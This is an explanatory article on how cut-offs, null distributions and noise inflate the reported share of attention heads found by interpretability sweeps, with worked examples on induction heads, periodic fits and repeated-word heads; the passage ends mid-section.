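# Setting cut-offs when searching attention heads for a feature, and how cut-offs inflate the reported share of heads

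## What a sweep across attention heads measures

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often want to know which heads do a particular job and how many there are. A common method is a sweep, in which they compute the same score for every head in the model, choose a cut-off, count each head above it as doing the job, and report the count as a percentage of all heads.

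The reported percentage of heads depends on the model, but also on where the researchers put the cut-off, how many heads without the behaviour score above it, and how many heads with the behaviour score below it.

### Heads and their attention patterns

For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula for what happens next:

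softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of dimensions in each key. The head compares the current token's query with the keys, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output at that token is the weighted average of the values.

The weights make up the head's attention pattern, a square table with one row per token. Each row shows how the head divided its attention among that token and the ones before it; in a model that writes from left to right, the entries for later tokens are zero. A head that always attends to the preceding token has weights close to one just beside the diagonal and close to zero elsewhere. The pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it copies from there, which depends on the values, or whether the rest of the network uses the result. Kadem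 and Zheng recount experiments in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing the model's predictions.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used as a test case in interpretability research, has 12 layers with 12 query heads each, or 144 in all. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 28 layers of 28 query heads for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, or 784. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers of 32 for Meta's 8B model, so a sweep of Llama-3.1-8B covers 1,024. In the two newer models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *RefineKV* (2026) lists eight key-value heads per layer for Llama-3.1-8B and four for Qwen2.5-7B, for totals of 256 and 112. Query heads are the natural unit for a sweep because each has its own attention pattern, but readers can't interpret a percentage of heads without knowing which kind the researchers counted.

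### One sweep from start to finish

The induction head is probably the best-known kind of attention head, and its score is simple enough to follow by hand. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties, prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Copying means that the head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to. The paper measures both on random tokens. In ordinary text a head might attend to "Lovelace" merely because it is a plausible next word, whereas in random text only the repetition can indicate which token comes next.

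Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, ran a complete sweep of this kind on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 50 random tokens, wrote them out twice in a row, and fed the result to the model. For each token in the second copy, they recorded each head's attention weight on the token that followed the same token in the first copy. They averaged these weights over the second copy and over 30 such sequences, giving each of the 1,024 heads a score between zero and one.

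Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the score as a formula. With N tokens in each copy, and a(i, j) for the attention from position i to position j:

induction score = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] / (N − 1)

For the sequence A B C D A B C D, N is 4. The score is the average of the attention weights from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D.

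Chen and colleagues computed a second score for copying and called a head an induction head if it was above the 95th percentile on both scores. Seven heads were, or 0.7% of the model. A cut-off at the 95th percentile of the model's own scores puts about 51 of 1,024 heads above it whatever the model contains, and two unrelated scores would still put two or three heads above both cut-offs. The 0.7% is therefore not a measure of the share of induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues didn't need that share, because they wanted to know whether ten heads that carry a user's stated opinion were just induction heads. None of the ten passed both cut-offs. All ten also scored at the level of no copying, which is better evidence that they aren't induction heads than their failure to pass the cut-offs.

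Other researchers have made different choices at nearly every step. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, repeated them four times and averaged over ten examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, averaged over 1,000 sequences. They followed earlier work in counting the top 2% of heads in each of 12 models as induction heads, so the 2% is an assumption of their study rather than a result. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) uses short children's stories instead of random tokens and reports five induction heads among 192. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, set the cut-off at the bend in the curve of sorted scores, but always drop heads that score 0.1 or less and keep those above 0.3.

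Fixed cut-offs like these transfer poorly between models. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean induction score of 0.34 for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for those of Qwen2.5-7B, so a cut-off of 0.3 is below the average in the first model and above it in the second. These averages are puzzling, because Yin and Steinhardt, using nominally the same score on other models, describe a long tail of low-scoring heads. Any cut-off also imposes a yes-or-no classification on what Olsson and colleagues had already noted was a continuum of measurements, although a clear subset of their heads scored well above chance.

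### What researchers do with the scores

Many sweeps are used only to find heads worth a closer look. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. The researcher chooses metrics for the axes, and the tool plots every head in a model as a point. The researcher then picks out heads at the extremes, reads passages on which a head attends strongly, and traces which features of the text drive its attention and what it writes to the output. One of the metrics is an induction score, computed on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens.

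In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found early-layer heads that copy literally and middle-layer heads that match more loosely. One middle-layer head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the sound at the end of a line of verse and then copying what followed. The induction score misses such heads because it counts only exact repeats of a token. This matters little to someone browsing heads, since another metric or passage may reveal the ones it misses, but it makes a count of induction heads wrong by an unknown amount.

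A different head in the same model complicates the count because it appears to do more than one job. Earlier work had identified it as measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues saw that it also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which is tokenized as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. They are fairly confident that these jobs are unrelated. A sweep for any one of the three could count this head correctly, so the resulting percentages would overlap and should not be added together. Nor does "x% of heads do this" mean "x% of heads are for this".

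Engineers use sweeps to decide which heads to keep. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, wanted to replace most of the attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B with components that need less memory. They switched off each of the 512 heads in turn and ranked them by how far accuracy fell on an artificial lookup task. With none of the original heads left, the rebuilt and retrained model reached 49.2% of the original's average score on tasks that require finding things in the text. Keeping five heads brought it to 88.3%, ten to 95.0% and twenty to 95.8%. Ten heads are 2% of the heads in the model, but this use of a sweep doesn't require 2% to be the true share of heads that do lookup. If a couple of the ten were included by mistake, the model would use a little more memory than it needed, and engineers could tell from the test scores whether anything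 important was missing.

An engineering setting can unintentionally become a claim about the model. *RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) saves memory by storing the full text only for the top 14% of heads by induction score and the top 1% by a related score. On one question-answering test it scored 45.48, compared with 46.94 for the intact model and 40.7 when random heads were protected instead. The paper also describes about 15% of heads as able to make effective use of distant text, but 15% is the sum of the two settings. The experiment shows that these heads were nearly enough for the task, but it gives no reason to think that the next head down the ranking lacks the ability.

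In other studies, the percentage is the finding. *The Readout Shortcut*, a 2026 paper on arithmetic in small language models, reports that after the words in the prompt were shuffled, 95.8% of the 336 heads in a Qwen model followed content more closely than position. Alongside this figure, it reports that none of the 336 heads met the criterion in a simulation of chance alone. An error in the percentage would be an error in the conclusion, so readers need at least the chance figure to judge it.

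### From the flagged share to the true share

A few statistical terms make the possible errors precise, and the induction score will do as the example.

The null distribution is the set of scores that heads produce when the feature is absent. To get one, a researcher could feed the model 100 random tokens without any repetition and average the same entries of the attention pattern as before. Any attention at those entries cannot be due to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Chen and colleagues give the null value of the score as zero, which is nearly right, since a head that spread its attention evenly over the text would score about 0.014. But setting a cut-off requires knowing the spread of the null scores as well as their centre, because some heads will have unusual attention patterns. With copies of 50 tokens, the target always lies 49 positions back, so a head that attended 49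 positions back regardless of content would get a perfect score without doing any induction.

A head's p-value is the fraction of the null distribution at or above the head's score. If 12 of 1,000 null scores are 0.2 or higher, a head that scores 0.2 has a p-value of 0.012. The p-value is not the probability that the head lacks the feature, which also depends on how common the feature is.

The false positive rate is the fraction of heads without the feature that score above the cut-off. It is 5% if the researcher sets the cut-off so that 5% of null scores exceed it and the null distribution suits the heads in question. Sensitivity is the fraction of heads with the feature that score above the cut-off. Heads like the rhyme-matching head in Claude Haiku 3.5 lower it if "induction" is meant to include loose matches. A sweep gives the flagged share, which is the fraction of all heads that score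 above the cut-off, but the reader wants to know the prevalence, which is the fraction of all heads that have the feature.

Every head either has the feature or lacks it, so the heads above the cut-off come from just two groups, and their shares add up:

**flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate**

Suppose that no head in Llama-3.1-8B has the feature. Prevalence is then zero, so the flagged share equals the false positive rate. At a rate of 5%, the sweep would flag about 51 of 1,024 heads, all false positives. It would flag about 39 heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 7 in GPT-2 small. Researchers can reduce these numbers by tightening the cut-off to allow for the number of heads they test. Otherwise, they will have enough false positives in Llama-3.1-8B to fill a figure, and some will look convincing because the sweep selects heads that appear to have the feature.

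The table applies the identity to a model with 1,024 heads. The inputs are invented.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flagged share | Heads flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 5% | 5.0% | 51 |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 6.7% | 69 |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 22.0% | 225 |
| 60% | 50% | 1% | 30.4% | 311 |

A feature present in 2% of heads shows up as 6.7%, more than three times too high, and nearly three quarters of the flagged heads do not have it. At a prevalence of 20% the same cut-off overstates the share by only a tenth. In the last row the error runs the other way, because a strict cut-off misses half of a common feature. Rearranging the identity gives the size of the error directly:

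flagged share − prevalence = (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate − prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

The reported percentage of heads with the feature is too high when false alarms outnumber misses. This easily happens with a rare feature, because almost every head lacks it and could be counted by mistake, while very few heads have it and could be missed.

A sweep alone measures only one of the four quantities, the flagged share. A flagged share of 6.7% is consistent with a prevalence of 2% at the rates in the table. It is also consistent with a prevalence of zero if the false positive rate is 6.7%, or with a prevalence of 13.4% if there are no false positives and the cut-off misses half the heads that have the feature. Researchers can measure the false positive rate by scoring heads on data in which the feature is absent. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a set of heads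 identified as having the feature by evidence other than the score.

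## Choosing a fit score and finding what it gives when the feature is absent

To choose a sensible cut-off, a researcher needs to know what heads score when they lack the feature. For some scores this is easy to work out. Guessing between two equally common labels gives an accuracy of 50%, and a head that attends to a target token as much as to any other has an attention ratio of one. For many other scores, researchers have to measure what heads without the feature get.

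In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) measured how closely a head's output at a token lines up with the value vector that the head computes for that same token. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is one for identical directions and zero for perpendicular ones. The average for GPT-2 small was 0.483. They then swapped in the value vector of a random earlier token. Across 5,408 heads in nine models, this substitute gave between 48% and 63% of the original score. In the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, it gave 0.198, compared with 0.340 originally. An average of 0.483 therefore doesn't by itself show that the heads in GPT-2 small mostly pass on information about the current token.

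The raw score generally falls as models get larger, but the excess over the substitute stays between 0.14 and 0.21 without a clear trend. The raw score therefore differs between models partly because the background differs.

### How often noise reaches an R² of 0.5

R² is the share of the variation in a set of values that a fitted curve accounts for, and it runs from zero to one. A head passes a cut-off of 0.5 if the curve accounts for at least half the variation in its values. Noise alone can reach 0.5, and how often it does depends on how many values the researcher has for each head and how many curves they try.

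Suppose a researcher suspects that some of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B follow the calendar. For each head, they measure the average attention to the name of each month, which gives 12 values. They then fit a wave with one cycle per year:

attention to month m = c + a cos(2πm/12) + b sin(2πm/12)

The constant c is the average, and a and b together set the height of the wave and the month when it peaks. The researcher counts a head as following the calendar if R² is above 0.5.

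Suppose that no head follows the calendar, and that each head's values are independent draws from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The five steps below derive the false positive rate, where n is the number of values and t is the cut-off.

1. Subtracting the average from n values leaves n − 1 independent directions in which they can vary.
2. The cosine and the sine take up two of these directions, and the fit cannot reach the other n − 3. Let F be the sum of squares in the first two and E the sum of squares in the rest, both divided by the variance of the noise. Then R² = F / (F + E).
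3. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so F and E are independent and follow chi-squared distributions with 2 and n − 3 degrees of freedom. With two degrees of freedom, the probability that F exceeds a value x is simply e^(−x/2).
4. R² is above t exactly when F is above E × t / (1 − t). For a given E, the probability of this is e^(−sE), where s = t / (2(1 − t)).
5. The average of e^(−sE) over all values of E is (1 + 2s)^(−(n−3)/2). Since 1 + 2s equals 1 / (1 − t), this simplifies to:

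**P(R² above t) = (1 − t)^((n−3)/2)**

Astronomers use the same formula when they search measurements of a star for regular cycles. *The generalised Lomb-Scargle periodogram* (Zechmeister and Kürster, 2009) lists it among several versions for differently scaled scores. With 12 values and a cut-off of 0.5, the formula gives a 0.5 to the power 4.5, or 4.4%, chance that a head passes when the feature is absent. The sweep would therefore flag about 45 of the 1,024 heads even if none of them followed the calendar.

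The researcher might also let the number of cycles vary, because a head could follow the seasons or the school terms. Twelve evenly spaced values allow five full waves, with one to five cycles per year. (At six cycles, the values alternate between high and low, and the sine term vanishes.) The five waves account for separate parts of the variation, so their R² values add up to at most one, and no two can both exceed 0.5 in the same head. The chance that one of them does is therefore the sum of the five separate probabilities, which is 22%, or about 226 heads. Zechmeister and Kürster's general formula for a search treats the frequencies as independent and gives 20%. Their approximation for small probabilities, which multiplies the single-frequency probability by the number of frequencies, is exact here. Researchers can also search over many options other than frequency on the same data.

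The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of values, always with a cut-off of 0.5 and 1,024 heads of pure noise.

| Values per head | Flagged with one preset wave | Waves available | Flagged with the best wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.7% (181 heads) | 3 | 53.0% (543 heads) |
| 12 | 4.4% (45) | 5 | 22.1% (226) |
| 16 | 1.1% (11) | 7 | 7.7% (79) |
| 24 | 0.07% (1) | 11 | 0.8% (8) |
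| 48 | 0.00002% (0) | 23 | 0.0004% (0) |

The same cut-off would flag more than half of the model's heads with eight values and practically none with 48. To keep the false positive rate for one preset wave at 5%, the researcher would need a cut-off of 0.70 with eight values, 0.49 with 12 and 0.12 with 48. An R² of 0.12 from 48 values is about as strong evidence against noise as an R² of 0.49 from 12, though a wave that explains 12% of a head's behaviour may not be worth reporting. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017), a guide for astronomers, similarly notes that spurious peaks become comparable in size to the true one when observations are few or noisy.

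### Smooth profiles make false positives more common

The formula assumes that the values are independent. The values in an attention profile often aren't, because a head that attends strongly to one position or month may well attend strongly to its neighbours too. Such autocorrelated values rise and fall slowly even when there is no periodic pattern, so a slow wave fits them well.

Averaging each month's noise in the example with that of the two months beside it, treating December and January as neighbours, keeps 83% of the variance at one cycle per year, 44% at two cycles, 11% at three, none at four and 6% at five. Much of the remaining variation is therefore in the yearly wave the researcher is looking for. The chance that this wave reaches an R² of 0.5 rises from 4.4% to 50%, so the sweep would flag about 515 heads. If the researcher picks the best of the five waves, the chance rises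 to 74%.

Similar problems occur elsewhere in interpretability research. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, warns of "phantom oscillations" in principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data. The analysis can show wave patterns when the data are merely smooth or noisy.

Shuffling the values does not solve this problem, because it removes the correlation between neighbouring values along with any signal. *High-Precision Multi-Period Analysis of the Ellipsoidal Variable Candidate TIC 470127886* (2025), a study of a single star, notes that the standard formula can be too optimistic when noise is correlated. It also builds a null distribution by shuffling the brightness measurements 5,000 times and recording the highest peak each time. Removing the correlation did little harm for this star, where the correlation left after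 the fit was only about 0.1. In the calendar example, shuffling the months would again give an estimated false positive rate of about 4.4%, while the real rate was 50%. The researcher would do better to measure the same heads on 12 words that have similar relations to their neighbours but no yearly cycle.

Smoothness also makes a correlation cut-off in a recent sweep hard to judge. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared heads in 17 language models with brain recordings of people completing patterns of symbols. It found two recurring attention profiles, one emphasising repeated symbols and the other the symbol that appears only once. A head counted as a carrier of a profile if its own profile correlated above 0.50 with the template, a cut-off equivalent to an R² of just 0.25. On average, 17.5% of all heads carried the first profile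 and 46.7% the second.

Each profile has 56 numbers, one for each of seven symbols in eight patterns. If the 56 numbers were independent, fewer than one noise profile in 10,000 would pass the cut-off. If they held only as much information as eight independent values, about 10% would. The second case may be closer, because heads in Llama-3.1-70B that matched one template tended to match the reverse of the other, with a correlation of −0.83, which suggests that the profiles differ mainly along one dimension. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret without a null distribution, but the main result of Pinier and colleagues doesn't depend on them. The team removed heads in order of score and found that removing the most brain-like heads did much less damage than removing heads chosen for their effect on the answer.

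### Ways to build a null distribution

When no formula applies, researchers can build a null distribution by removing the feature and rerunning the whole procedure. They can remove the feature in several ways, each of which rules out a different explanation for a high score.

| Null | What the researcher changes | What a score well above it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which label goes with which example | A fit so flexible that it would find a pattern in any labelling |
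| Shuffled positions | Which tokens count as the target | A head that would score as well on any target |
| Random weights | Some or all of the model's trained weights | An effect of the architecture or the input text alone |
| Partly trained checkpoint | How much training the model has had | A pattern that exists before the model has the ability |
| Matched control prompts | The one property of the text that defines the feature | A response to length, format or topic |

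Shuffling the labels suits scores that measure how well a head's output predicts a label. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses shuffled labels to build a separate null distribution for each of the 784 heads in a Qwen-7B model. The score is the probability that a prediction ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper sets each head's cut-off two standard deviations above the average of its shuffled scores. The median cut-off was 0.727 in Qwen-7B and 0.607 in the smaller Qwen-3B, partly because the null distributions in the larger model have heavy tails.

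Shuffling the labels doesn't show whether a head responds to the feature or to something correlated with it. If the positive examples happen to be longer, a head that responds to length will score far above the shuffled values, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and length.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) scores induction heads by dividing a head's attention to the correct target by what it would be if the head spread its attention evenly. To set a noise floor, Xu computed this score 500 times per model with a random token as the target and took the 99th percentile. If no head favoured the correct target, about 1% of heads should exceed this floor. The actual share was 4.7% in OLMo 1B, 25.8% in Pythia 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. But when Xu switched off heads in Pythia 1B, six accounted for the full effect on induction. Most heads above the noise floor therefore seem to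 favour the target slightly, or for reasons unrelated to induction.

The same paper shows why readers need the exact definition of a score. Attention can't exceed one, so by Xu's formula no head can score higher than the number of tokens in the text. But Xu reports scores in the millions for heads that attend to the previous token. The code must have divided by something much smaller than the formula's baseline of evenly spread attention, so readers can't convert a cut-off of "50 times baseline" into an amount of attention.

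Random weights come in several versions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared four stand-ins for a trained model:

- a copy with all weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the embeddings are the vectors that represent individual tokens)
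- the model's own weights from before training
- the trained model with random noise in place of its embeddings, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation

They trained sparse autoencoders on each version to break its activity down into many separate components. A language model then wrote an explanation of each component and used it to try to predict where the component would be active. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the randomised models overlapped with those for the trained one. Only the noise version scored close to chance. A researcher who used that version as the only null would have wrongly concluded that the scores reflect what the model learned, because consistent embeddings were enough to produce them.

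A random network can also be too weak a baseline. Xu notes that heads with random weights spread their attention over all positions. Almost any trained head that concentrates its attention will stand out from them, whatever it concentrates on.

Partly trained checkpoints avoid this to some extent, since their weights already reflect the statistics of ordinary text, but the researcher must know from other evidence that the ability is still missing. In three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu found that induction heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through would be useless as a null for induction, and one from before the heads formed might differ little from a random network. Checkpoints are more useful for abilities that appear late.

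Matched control prompts keep the trained model as it is and change only the text. One example is the sequence of random tokens without repeats, described earlier for the induction score. These prompts are often the most informative null for attention heads, because a trained head can have many attention patterns that a randomly initialized head lacks. They are also the hardest to design, because the researcher has to think of the alternative explanation first.

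### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond, because the researchers had deliberately tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with a language model.

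The model was Google's BERT with random weights, so it had learned nothing. The experiment fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its internal activity over each sentence. It then reduced each layer's activity to principal components and correlated each component with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, which with 300 sentences requires a correlation of only about 0.11, or an R² of 0.013. The paper deliberately applies no correction for the number of components, and according to the paper, the correlations would probably not survive one.

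In the second half of the demonstration, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity) used the random network's activity to predict the sentiment of reviews it had not seen, with what the paper calls "nontrivial" accuracy. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so sentences containing "wonderful" still produce different activity from sentences containing "dreadful". The probe learned this difference, so its accuracy was not a fluke of multiple testing, even though the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

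The paper therefore distinguishes effects that are large relative to chance from effects that are large relative to a random network. It reports three experiments, each with 100 randomised models for comparison. In the first, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences far better than chance. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers came closer.

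The second experiment used parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The middle layers of BERT did beat the random networks, but by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The other layers may well carry information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the individual words.

In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The randomised models kept their trained embeddings, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. An R² of 0.45 should therefore be compared with 0.38 rather than zero. Compared with zero, it would look like good evidence that the network computes a map of the world.

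If a researcher trains a probe on each attention head and counts the heads whose probes beat guessing, the share may approach 100% for any property that is easy to read off the words. That share would be weak evidence of what the heads do.

The number of random networks also limits how small a p-value can be. The paper computes the p-value as (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random networks and k is the number of those that score at least as high as the trained one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. These are small enough for a single test, but not for testing 1,024 heads separately.

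### Positive controls

Researchers also need a positive control, which tests whether the sweep can find the feature by running the same procedure on a case where the feature is known to be present. Without one, a result of 0% could mean either that no head has the feature or that the method doesn't work.

In the calendar example, the researcher could add a yearly wave of known size to the noise. If the wave and the noise have equal variance, 12 values give an R² above 0.5 in 72% of cases, which is the sensitivity for waves of that strength.

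In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a positive control showing that explained variance (R²), a popular score, can be a poor guide to how many features a sparse autoencoder has recovered. They invented 3,200 features, each a random direction, and created artificial network activity by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover the features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four types reached an explained variance of 0.71. Three of them had recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth had recovered 43%.

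When the features were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9% of them. Another type found three of the 3,200, despite an explained variance (R²) of about 0.67. Researchers who had only the R² would not have suspected that the method had missed nearly all the features.

A feature may be easier or harder to find in artificial data than in a real model, so some researchers plant the feature in a model during training. Xu trained a small model six times on children's stories mixed with the task of recalling a code word given earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, so some part of each had to carry it out. In one model, Xu's method picked out four heads in the first layer. Switching them off cut accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while switching off four other heads in the same layer made no difference. The other five models used different heads, so a method that only favoured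 certain positions in the network would have failed.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents 35 models that process ordinary text but have units designed to be interpretable. Because these units are known, they can be used to check the results of other methods. The paper's examples concern neurons, however, so checking sweeps of attention heads would require a similar set of models with known heads.

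### A worked case: heads that detect repeated words

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) used several of these checks, and one overturned part of the original result. Balogh looked for heads that detect whether a token has already appeared in the text, and modeled this detection on the Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes gives a false match for one that isn't, and this happens more often as the set grows.

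Balogh wrote 100 sets of three sentences. In one version a word occurred twice, as "doctor" might in a sentence about a doctor examining a patient and then prescribing medicine. In another version no important word was repeated, and in the third a synonym such as "physician" took the place of the second "doctor". A head passed if it met three conditions:

- Its average attention from a repeated word to the first occurrence was more than three times its attention from a non-repeated word to a random earlier position. Balogh calls this ratio selectivity.
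- It missed fewer than 10% of repeats, where a miss means that less than 0.01 of its attention went to the first occurrence.
- Its average attention to the first occurrence was above 0.05.

Four of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small passed the cut-off of three, with selectivities of 146, 74, 53 and 51. The next highest was 2.7, so any cut-off between 2.7 and 51 would have given the same four heads. (A figure caption puts the other 140 heads at or below one, which can't be right if the fifth is at 2.7.) The ranking within the four is less reliable. The heads at 146 and 53 gave the same average attention to repeated words, 0.478, and differ only because this was divided by baselines of 0.003 and 0.009, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies small differences.

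Balogh also reports that none of 10,000 random groups of four heads had an average selectivity as high as these four. This result was almost certain, because the four were the highest-scoring heads in the model.

A wide gap in the scores shows that a group of heads is unusual, but not that the label for the group is right. Balogh went on to test whether the heads behave like Bloom filters as the text fills up with different words. The test measured how often a head put more than 0.1 of its attention on the earlier text when the current token was new. For a Bloom filter with m bits and k hash functions (rules that assign each item to bits), the rate of false matches after n items is approximately:

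(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

In the first version of the experiment, texts with more distinct words were also longer. Head L3H0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) followed this curve with an R² of 0.99, and the fitted size was 59 bits, close to the 64 dimensions of each head in GPT-2 small. When Balogh repeated the experiment with every text padded to 200 tokens, the head no longer followed the curve.

| Different tokens | L3H0 | Ordinary heads | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | 1 − e^(−n/5) |
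|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |

L3H0 gave false matches for every new token, however few words the text contained, and so did the ordinary heads that Balogh used for comparison. This isn't surprising, since a head has to put its attention somewhere and 0.1 is a low cut-off. This measure therefore gives 100% when the feature is absent, and L3H0 scored 100% throughout. Balogh reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends broadly to earlier text.

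Balogh attributes the original curve to the length of the texts. A second control fits this explanation less well, because L3H0 stayed at 100% on texts with 50 different tokens and lengths from 55 to 200. The cause of the curve remains somewhat unclear, but the curve was not evidence of a Bloom filter.

Of the remaining three heads, only L1H11 follows the Bloom filter formula. Balogh reports an R² of 1.0, with a fitted size of about five bits. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fit has two adjustable parameters and only five data points. Three of those points are at 100%, which any curve that levels off at the top would match, so only two informative points remain for two parameters. A plain exponential curve with a single parameter, set to five, has an R² of 0.999 (last column of the table). The fitted number of hash functions is 0.86, although a real Bloom filter needs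 at least one. Balogh acknowledges that five points allow little comparison between formulas and puts more weight on the general shape.

L0H1 and L0H5 detect repetition better, but they don't fit the theory. At 180 different tokens, a 64-bit Bloom filter would give false matches more than 94% of the time, whereas these heads gave them 4.0% and 0.7% of the time. All three surviving heads were among the top four on an existing score for duplicate-token heads, which earlier researchers had identified in a study of repeated names. There is good evidence that the three heads respond to repeated words in general, but only two data points support the claim that any of them is a Bloom filter.

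Two other checks failed to catch L3H0. Balogh ran the four heads on 761 Wikipedia passages, and L3H0 had a selectivity of 15.4, well above the cut-off of three. A head that attends broadly to earlier text can also pass this rule on new text. Balogh then applied the rule to a version of GPT-2 small with random weights, and no head passed. This rules out the architecture as an explanation, but L3H0's broad attention to earlier text could also be a product of training.

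Balogh switched off the four original heads in two ways and got conflicting results. Setting their output to zero raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) by 14.3% on sentences with repeated words and hardly changed it on the others. Replacing their output with its average raised perplexity by 9.3% on sentences with repeats and by 13.0% on those without. Balogh considers the second method more reliable and concludes that the heads also do other work.

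Balogh applied the three-part rule to three more models.

| Model | Heads | Heads that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 4 (3 after the length control) | 2.8% (2.1%) |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 3 | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 27 | 3.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 4 | 2.8% |

The paper's comparison uses 2.1% for GPT-2 small, which makes that model look different from Pythia-160M. But Balogh reports the length control only for GPT-2 small. Before that control, the two models had the same count. The counts for the other three models may include heads like L3H0.

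The paper also shows the gap between passing and failing heads for GPT-2 small only. After the control, GPT-2 large has nine times as many passing heads as GPT-2 small, and some of them could have selectivities just above three. If so, a slightly different cut-off would change the 3.8% figure considerably.

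## Placing the cut-off, and how far the count moves with it

Balogh's scores for GPT-2 small had a wide gap, so the exact cut-off was unimportant. Most sweeps produce no such gap. The count then depends on how many heads score near the cut-off, and moving the cut-off by an amount that would hardly matter for any one head can double or triple the reported percentage.

### How a small change in scores multiplies the count

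Suppose the scores of 1,024 heads follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the researcher counts heads above 0.5. The cut-off is two standard deviations above the mean, so 23 heads (2.3%) pass. Now suppose every score rises by 0.05, perhaps because the researcher chose slightly easier prompts. The cut-off is then 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 68 heads (6.7%) pass. Raising the average score by a sixth has roughly tripled the count.

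Measurement error can also raise the count without changing the average. If the mean stays at 0.30 but testing each head on too few prompts adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.141, because variances add. The cut-off is then 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, and 81 heads (7.9%) pass.

The noise raises as many scores as it lowers, but far more heads have true scores just below the cut-off than just above it. As a result, about 66 of the 81 flagged heads have true scores below 0.5, while only about eight heads with true scores above 0.5 are missed. With four times as many prompts, the noise would halve and the number of flagged heads would drop to 38. Two researchers could therefore apply the same cut-off to the same model and report percentages that differ by a factor of two, only because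 one used fewer prompts.

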